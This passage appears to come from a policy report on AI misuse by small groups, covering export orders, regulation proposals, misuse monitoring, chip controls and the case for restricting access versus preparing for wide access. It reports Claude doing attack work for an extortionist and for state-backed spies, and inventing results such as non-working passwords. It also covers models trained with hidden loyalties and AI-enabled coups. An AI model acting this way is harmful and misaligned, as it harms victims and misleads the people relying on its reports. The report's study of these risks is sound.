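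Amodei thinks the government should have to follow a "well-defined administrative process" to block a release, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. A law of this kind would have let the government stop Fable 5 in June, but would have required the government to explain why. Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could put the public at risk. But he opposes halting AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

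Pacing could help or hurt society's preparation for misuse. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of the best open-weight developer and delays a model by two months. If the open developer does not slow down, it will release an equivalent model four months after the leader instead of six, leaving defenders less time to adapt. If it relies on copying the leader's outputs, known as distillation, it may slow down too. Amodei therefore combines pacing with tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation.

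### Who would benefit from the law?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The main objection is that they amount to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself. The conservative Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the proposals. Writers who favour regulation had already raised similar worries about Amodei's September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted rules but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

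The economic part of this objection is strong. Suppose testing and audits cost each company $5 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 66 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a start-up that had spent $24 million on its only large training run, costs would rise by about a fifth. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies.

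A size threshold is the usual way to spare small companies, but it is difficult to set. In October Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, which Sacks said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Falling training costs support his prediction. Training at that level costs about $24 million today, and would cost $6 million in 2030 if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two years. But training methods are also improving, so raising the threshold to protect start-ups would exempt some models that a small group could misuse.

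Anthropic's interest in the rules does not show that they are bad. Some of the proposals would burden the leading company more than its rivals, since a waiting period for much stronger models mostly affects whoever has them first. The secret framework may favour large companies more than a published law would, because smaller developers could read the law and challenge it in court. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having people who do not depend on AI companies write the tests and set the threshold.

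Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passed. Supporters would then need two-thirds of each house to override it.

### What the June order did to attackers

The order was poorly suited to the threat from small groups. Its legal argument about diversion concerned foreign intelligence services, which belong to states. Nationality is also a poor way to identify dangerous people. An American extremist would not have needed a licence to use Fable 5, while a Canadian protecting an American bank's computers would have. In practice both lost access, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

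Attackers could also use many other models. Anthropic says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout, could find the same flaws that had alarmed the government. Open-weight models were unaffected too. Commerce can't recall files that people have already downloaded, and it has little power over a Chinese developer. The criminals who began using ARTEX later that summer mostly ran it on cheap DeepSeek models, and a letter to an American company would not have prevented that.

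The order may have made open-weight models more attractive. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 learned that the US government could remove the model without warning. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. RANE warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. If customers switch to open-weight models, providers will be able to monitor less of the world's AI use.

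The June order showed that a government can get a company to withdraw a model within hours if the company runs the model on its own computers. Nobody could do that with ARTEX, which kept spreading after its developer took it down. This power would be valuable if a new model turned out to give amateurs a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. There is no public evidence that Fable 5 did so.

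Reviewing models before release addresses the threat better, because new abilities tend to appear first at a few large companies. Thirty days would give officials and selected defenders time to repair some software before attackers had the same help. The review would matter most for open-weight models, but in August it reportedly did not cover them.

Other parts of the 2 June order would help defend against attacks made with any model. They set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, the Commerce letter cut off infrastructure companies that were using Mythos 5 for defence, and those that were approved got it back after two weeks.

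## Watching how models are used: misuse found in 2025 and checks on customers

The June export order cut off every user of Fable and Mythos because Anthropic could not tell which ones were foreign. Monitoring is more selective, since the company leaves a model running and closes only the accounts of customers it finds misusing it. Anthropic disclosed two cases in 2025 that show what monitoring can achieve and how little of it outsiders can check.

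### One criminal, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, in fields such as healthcare, government and the emergency services.

The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them as ransomware does. Claude looked for weakly protected entry points, helped with the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

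Anthropic gave no figure for the share of the work that AI did, and its descriptions suggest different levels of human involvement. In August it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but in November it wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the same case. It also did not explain how it found the criminal. It banned the accounts, began building a detector for this type of activity and gave technical details to partners.

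This case is one of the better examples of a single person doing what used to take a gang. But the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience, and nobody has shown how much the same person could have done without AI.

### A state-backed group, about 30 targets

The second case involved a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, though some press coverage wrongly reported that all 30 targets had been breached.

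Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also overstated and sometimes invented results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them.

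At the campaign's peak, the agents made several requests a second. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This probably stopped some attacks, but the group appears to have already passed its access to some networks on to other teams.

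Outside experts disagreed about the evidence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately.

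Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. This is the more serious criticism because it concerns uplift. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. He also said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had done. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent seems to exclude that work.

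The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would suppress open-source models. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, but that doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, and admitting that spies used its product was bad publicity. The bigger problem is that only Anthropic holds the full record.

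### From an automatic flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. A classifier can block an answer at once or flag the account for staff to review. Staff then read the flagged material, consider innocent explanations and check what else the account has done, because a security tester and a thief may ask the same question about a network. If they conclude that the user broke the rules, the company can limit or close the account and share what it learned with other AI companies, the victims and the police.

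AI companies also use outside information to find misuse. In 2025 Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Public reports led it to the first accounts, and details from other companies led it to more.

In a May 2026 case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Investigators looked further, partly because the work was to take place at a military institute, and found a service that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not sell it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

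Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. Finding so few accounts among so many customers is both a statistical and a technical problem.

### 900 true alarms and 100,000 false ones

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

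| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent users, but fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags are malicious. Innocent users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

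If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, about 111 innocent people would lose their accounts for each malicious user banned, so the company needs people to review each case first. At ten minutes per case, this would take almost 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. If the detector flagged that many people every month, the company would need more than 100 reviewers.

Review also intrudes on privacy. To find 900 malicious users, employees would have to read private conversations of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would help a lot, but it would still leave 11 false alarms for each true one.

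The figures are invented. The problem is also worse for some kinds of misuse than others. Few ordinary customers make several requests a second for days, so a large automated attack is fairly easy to tell apart from normal use. Misuse is harder to spot in a question about growing bacteria, which could come from a student, a brewer or a terrorist.

### Asking who the customer is

A company can also check customers before giving them access, as DNA suppliers already do. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily ask for proof of identity from people who want fewer restrictions on security work. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require AI developers to verify who their customers are.

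Anthropic now thinks that advanced biology needs such checks too. Its investigators found scientists using Claude to redesign toxins, in projects that could lead to medicines or weapons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge a user's purpose in this kind of work, and that it should offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users.

Vetting helps most against amateurs with no plausible reason to ask, and less against trained insiders. Bruce Ivins, the suspected 2001 anthrax attacker, worked in biodefence and would presumably have passed vetting. One of the researchers Anthropic banned also worked in what the company called a "credible institutional context".

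Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips is a customer of a cloud company, not an AI company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025. The department has never adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the consultation closed in April 2024.

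The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, had objected that the draft lacked a "coherent and rational scope" and left unclear what an adequate identity check would involve. The proposal also left a gap in checks on small groups because, like the June export order, it covered only foreigners.

### Remote access and the location of chips

The checks that the United States has adopted concern China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China only if the company receiving the chips screens its own remote users.

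Until 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad could rent out chips to customers even if shipping those chips to the customers' countries required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under a stricter rule that took effect that day, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

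Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed summed across all the chips involved. This is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. A small group needs about eight H100s to run a leading open model, so the rule will rarely affect small groups. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

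The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting data centres, having companies attest to the chips' location, and having the chips respond to a signal.

In one common design for the third method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only it can answer, then times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location.

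The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

The bill gained support in early December, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip export measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has not passed yet.

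The last column of the table is a judgement.

| Check | Legal status in early December 2026 | Effect on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of AI customers | Voluntary | Some, if the group wants a restricted model |
| Identity of foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | Some, if the group is foreign and rents from an American provider |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Almost none |
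| Location of exported chips | In a bill that Congress has not passed | Almost none |

Chip tracking does little about small groups because it shows where a chip is, not how it is used. It is meant to catch smugglers who supply Chinese companies with hundreds or thousands of chips. It would also miss the older, uncontrolled chips that Puri studied.

### Stolen keys, resellers and private machines

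Even a careful identity check shows only who opened an account, and someone else may be using it. Businesses connect their software to AI models with access keys, and anyone who steals a key can use the model in the owner's name. In one case Anthropic investigated, an extortionist used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Resellers cause the same problem on a larger scale. They open accounts and sell access to people the AI company would refuse or doesn't know about. One account that Anthropic traced was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Closing such an account can cut off harmless customers along with the dangerous one, and a large reseller soon opens new ones.

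Resale also puts customers' privacy at risk. Anthropic found that resellers often save and sell their customers' conversations without permission. It also accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as its own model's. Those customers had no way of knowing that an American company could see their data.

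According to Anthropic, seven Chinese developers have used fraudulent access to train their own models on Claude's answers. It says the largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its counts. If it is right, resale undermines monitoring by hiding who is using the model and by improving models that some of the same developers later release for anyone to download.

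Monitoring and identity checks do not cover open models run on private machines, and many of ARTEX's users could run models this way. If an attacker rented a server instead, the cloud company might know who paid for it but would not normally read the model's output.

### The civil-liberties objection

People discuss their illnesses, marriages, legal troubles and politics with AI models. A company that monitors for misuse has software examine all these conversations, although almost none of the users are suspected of anything. Users who know this may stop asking about sensitive subjects, and a dissident or an abused spouse may have good reason not to show a passport before using a model. Collected identity documents can also be stolen, and South Korea had thefts of personal data after it required websites to verify commenters' identities.

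The government may also be watching users indirectly, through the records AI companies keep. American courts have long held that people lose much of their constitutional protection for records they give to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that principle for mobile phone location data in 2018, but how it applies to chats with an AI model is less settled. Anthropic points out that AI companies now learn things about threats that governments don't know, and uses this to argue for sharing information, but the same fact worries civil libertarians.

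Anthropic's biology investigations show how broad such monitoring can become. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says it does not accuse the scientists in its published cases of intending harm. It banned several of them for using Claude from countries where it is not sold, which is much easier to prove than intent to harm.

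A company or a legislature could limit monitoring in several ways. One is to use narrow triggers, so that the company looks only for a few serious harms and only where they are likely. Suppose the detector in the earlier example examined only the 1 million users who do a certain risky type of work, and 800 of the 1,000 malicious users were among them. It would catch 720 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly two in five flagged users would be malicious. The other 99 million users would not be examined. But the company would miss 280 malicious users, compared with 100 if it examined everyone.

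Retention rules would make companies delete conversations after a set time unless a reviewer had found a specific reason to keep them. Deleting them too early would hinder investigations. Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign after noticing it, and the extortionist had been active for about a month. A limit of a few months would have been long enough in both cases, without creating a permanent archive of every user's conversations.

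Users also need a way to appeal, since most of the people a detector flags will be innocent. If a law punished companies for every dangerous user they failed to report, they would report far too many users. American banks, which face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, send the government millions of reports a year.

Outside auditors could check whether a company keeps to these limits by reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts, measuring how often the detector was wrong and seeing what the company had passed to the police. If bound by confidentiality, they could also examine evidence that Anthropic shares only in private, including the logs behind its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the spies' work.

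## Restrict access or prepare for wide access

Monitoring and identity checks don't hinder an attacker who already has a good open-weight model. Some writers conclude that governments must stop the most dangerous models from spreading. Others think these models will spread anyway and that society should prepare. Most accept some of both approaches, so they disagree mainly about how long restriction can last and what should get money and effort first.

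### Chips as uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for restriction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and propose deterrence as a separate strategy for rivalry between great powers.

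Their model is the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in which governments guard the ingredients. For AI, they would guard three things:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need licences that name the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stay where the owner says they are. A chip could also shut itself down if someone smuggled it abroad.
- **Weights.** AI companies would protect their models against terrorists and disloyal employees. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
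- **Safeguards.** Companies would filter requests and check their customers, and governments would test the results. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect companies to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. They think doing so could take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also think publishing dangerous weights could be a greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons.

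Their argument rests on the offence-defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the choice debatable. They would restrict AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure, because cures take a long time to develop and a power company may run software that it can't update for years.

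But the balance between attack and defence also depends on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a browser with frequent updates is much easier to defend than a power grid. The same flaw-finding model can therefore favour the defender of one target and the attacker of another, so it is hard to place on either side of their line.

### A capability that keeps getting cheaper

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, answered them in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she objects to keeping the capability from such people indefinitely.

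Her main argument is that a rule about the frontier has to cover only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability from terrorists has to cover everyone who can afford it. That group grows as the ability gets cheaper.

Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would have started by monitoring large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become both more intrusive and less effective.

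She applies this to chips. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running a leading open model in a basement, which takes about eight GPUs.

Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. Once a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, defenders know roughly what attackers will have later. They could use the time to train the staff of power and water companies, put the best AI into ordinary security software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many related viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas as a sketch.

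She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide access for a limited time, which is a mild form of nonproliferation. The other is to predict dangerous abilities earlier, for example through uplift trials. She admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

### Layers that fail together

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. This is a little unfair to Hendrycks and his co-authors, who propose several layers of protection because each has gaps. But the layers have a common weakness.

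If three independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attackers, together they let through one in 1,000. But if one attacker in 20 can get an equally capable open-weight model, all three layers fail at once for that attacker, who needs only a few chips, downloads the weights legally and can remove the safeguards. More than 5 per cent of attackers then get through, about 50 times as many as before.

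Kapoor and Narayanan also object to what strict control would do to government. They are most wary of measures that take effect before anyone has shown harm, burden people who did not cause it, and bypass normal lawmaking. They do not reject every restriction, and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. But they ask people who want more restrictions to say where they would stop, since each cheaper model would create pressure for wider controls.

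Supporters of preparing for wide access point to software security as a success. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. The change was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock large websites offline. Software is also a poor guide to biology, because nobody can fix biological vulnerabilities by sending out an update.

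Resilience is hard to achieve because many people have to act, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments have to follow the advice. A president can restrict a few companies by signing one order, so restriction looks attractive even when it achieves less.

### Before, during and after an attack

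"Resilience" is a broad term that covers several kinds of measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs and wider damage follows. Restriction acts on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three by helping society avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

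The third column of the table follows their example of terrorists attacking infrastructure, and the last is a judgement.

| Type of measure | What it does | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute attackers abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend | Reduces the first harm | AI that finds and repairs flaws, shared warnings | Early detection, masks, vaccines |
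| Remedy | Limits the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals, practice in restarting the grid | Treatments, spare hospital capacity |

Remedies get the least attention in arguments about AI, although the money spent on them is not wasted if the feared attack never comes. A hospital's generator works whether a terrorist, a foreign state or a storm cuts the power.

Some measures fit both approaches. Screening DNA orders denies attackers a material, as nonproliferation does, but doesn't restrict AI models, so Toner recommends it, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

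### What six months of delay is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan say that restriction can gain a few months at most. Most of the evidence suggests that open models lag behind closed ones by three months to a year, which roughly supports their claim. But that lag was measured while any developer was allowed to publish its weights, so it does not show how long a ban would delay wide access if every leading country enforced it.

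The value of a delay also depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a dangerous ability becomes widely available six months after it first appears, and restriction adds another six months. Suppose also that defenders start work on the day it appears. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Defence | Time needed | Months unprotected without the restriction | Months unprotected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
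| Repairing a flaw in a browser | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Updating a hospital's older computers | 9 months | 3 | 0 |
| Building vaccine factories and training hospital staff | 60 months | 54 | 48 |

The extra delay doesn't help the browser, whose developer already had enough time, but it gives the hospital the time it lacked to protect its computers. For the vaccine factories, it shortens the dangerous period from 54 months to 48. If attacks came once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one before the factories and staff were ready would fall from about 36 per cent to 33 per cent.

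Starting earlier would help more. If good forecasts let the builders begin a year before the ability appeared, the unprotected period would fall to 42 months and the chance of an attack to about 30 per cent, even without the restriction. The benefits of forecasting and delay add together, which supports Toner's advice to pursue both. But if nobody starts until attackers have the model, the unprotected period lasts 60 months with or without the restriction, which only postpones it.

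Real defences vary as much in speed as the invented ones. Mozilla could repair Firefox during the nine weeks of Project Glasswing. British regulators authorised their first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Most people then waited months more for a dose. A nursing degree usually takes at least three years. Even defences against cyberattacks can be slow. Damaged power-grid transformers can take years to replace, so the grid's owner would need to order spares long beforehand.

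Defenders don't always use the time they have, either. Web defenders had more than twelve years between the retirement of 1024-bit keys and the factoring records of 2026, and mostly used them well. But the United States first issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and still does not require every supplier to screen. This delay is a serious objection to relying on adaptation buffers, but a government that has not required universal screening in 16 years probably wouldn't do so if given another six months.

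The case for restricting access is strongest in biology, because defences take a long time to build and a single release could spread around the world. But restrictions are unlikely to last until those defences are ready, so governments would need to start building them now and control materials in the meantime.

### The few who keep access

Restricting access to a capability leaves it with the companies and officials who decide on access. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such people might use advanced AI to seize power. They would have a company or a state behind them, so they would not be a small group in the sense used here, but there might be only a handful of them.

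Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, such refusals would no longer protect against a takeover.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. And a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

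Access control makes the third danger worse. The strictest form of differential access, "deny by default", could protect the public from terrorists, but it could also leave the government's opponents, the courts and the press without a model as capable as the government's.

A coup carried out with AI is a more speculative danger than most of the misuse by small groups described so far. It requires AI that can replace many soldiers and civil servants, and nobody has attempted one. But milder forms of the problem already exist. Anthropic chose which security companies got Claude Mythos first, and the US government reviews models under rules it refuses to publish.

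Publishing every model would not solve the problem. It would help spread decision-making power, which Bernardi and colleagues list among the benefits of open development, but a citizen with an open model and eight GPUs could still do far less than a company with a better model and several hundred thousand chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors also oppose giving one government project a monopoly on the most advanced AI, partly because they expect rival states to sabotage it.

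The usual replies are oversight, several providers and audited access, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend versions of all three:

- **Oversight** means that people outside the leadership can see how the company or government uses its own models. Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the company's own executives. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would help here, provided that the companies did not choose the evaluators.
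- **Several providers** would keep an army or a ministry from depending on one company's AI, so that one executive or one model with a hidden loyalty could not control everything. Legislatures and courts could have their own access. The drawback is that every additional holder of a dangerous model is another place from which someone can steal it. Several companies may also offer little protection if they all obey the same government.
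- **Audited access** requires published rules and an independent check on who received a model, who was turned down and what the users did with it. Auditors can also test a model for hidden loyalties, although nobody can yet be sure of finding one that its makers concealed well.

Nine weeks of exclusive access to a restricted model can give a company an advantage, but years of it can make the company very hard to challenge. This is another reason to prefer Toner's temporary delays to a permanent ban.

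### Washington and Beijing

Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, and an American ban would not stop them, so the plan that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose can't work without China's cooperation. They think China has its own reasons to cooperate, since an engineered disease would threaten it too. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States similarly helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons, because terrorists who got hold of them would have threatened everyone.

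In a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, American and Chinese experts have discussed how such cooperation might work. Chan proposes common safety rules, so that attackers can't choose whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. The two governments could also share information about people who misuse AI. An emergency hotline would help if a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

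The Chinese participants support cooperation but want less restriction than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Qi Haotian warns that broad limits could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between two countries will not be enough and wants to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". That phrase would presumably cover many of America's chip controls.

The US and Chinese governments have slowly begun to talk about AI. Zheng writes that their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed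 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The discussion therefore left out chips, the first of the three things that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to guard.

After a summit in Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

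An alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not restrict anyone's access to a model. Closer cooperation against hacking will be hard. The United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. But Chinese state-backed groups have used the same ARTEX software as criminals, so telling Beijing how the United States detects the criminals would also help the state-backed groups.

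Biology looks more promising, because neither government could control an epidemic once it began. A ban on publishing the weights of expert-level virology models would still be hard to write. In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors reported that some models already beat experts on virology tests. If open models lag by about a year or less, anyone can probably download models with similar scores by now. A limit based on such scores would come too late. A limit based on proven help to amateurs would require trials like Active Site's, which are too slow to keep up with new releases.

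### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

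Misuse by small groups thus appears only at the end of the fourth point, and Burnham did not say how countries would prevent it. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, an agreement could cover most of the important developers. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries' support. Britain is prioritising an international agreement over its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it could have neither for some time.

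Britain can strengthen its defences without anyone else's agreement. Burnham's government has put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. A bill would set tougher security rules for essential services such as energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government services, although Burnham suspects that attackers used AI in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government has promised only to review whether to include them.

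National preparation also has limits. A browser fix protects users in every country, but spare hospital beds in Britain do little for a country with few of its own. An epidemic that starts in that country can still reach Britain. Qi therefore wants the United States and China to help poorer countries build their own defences.
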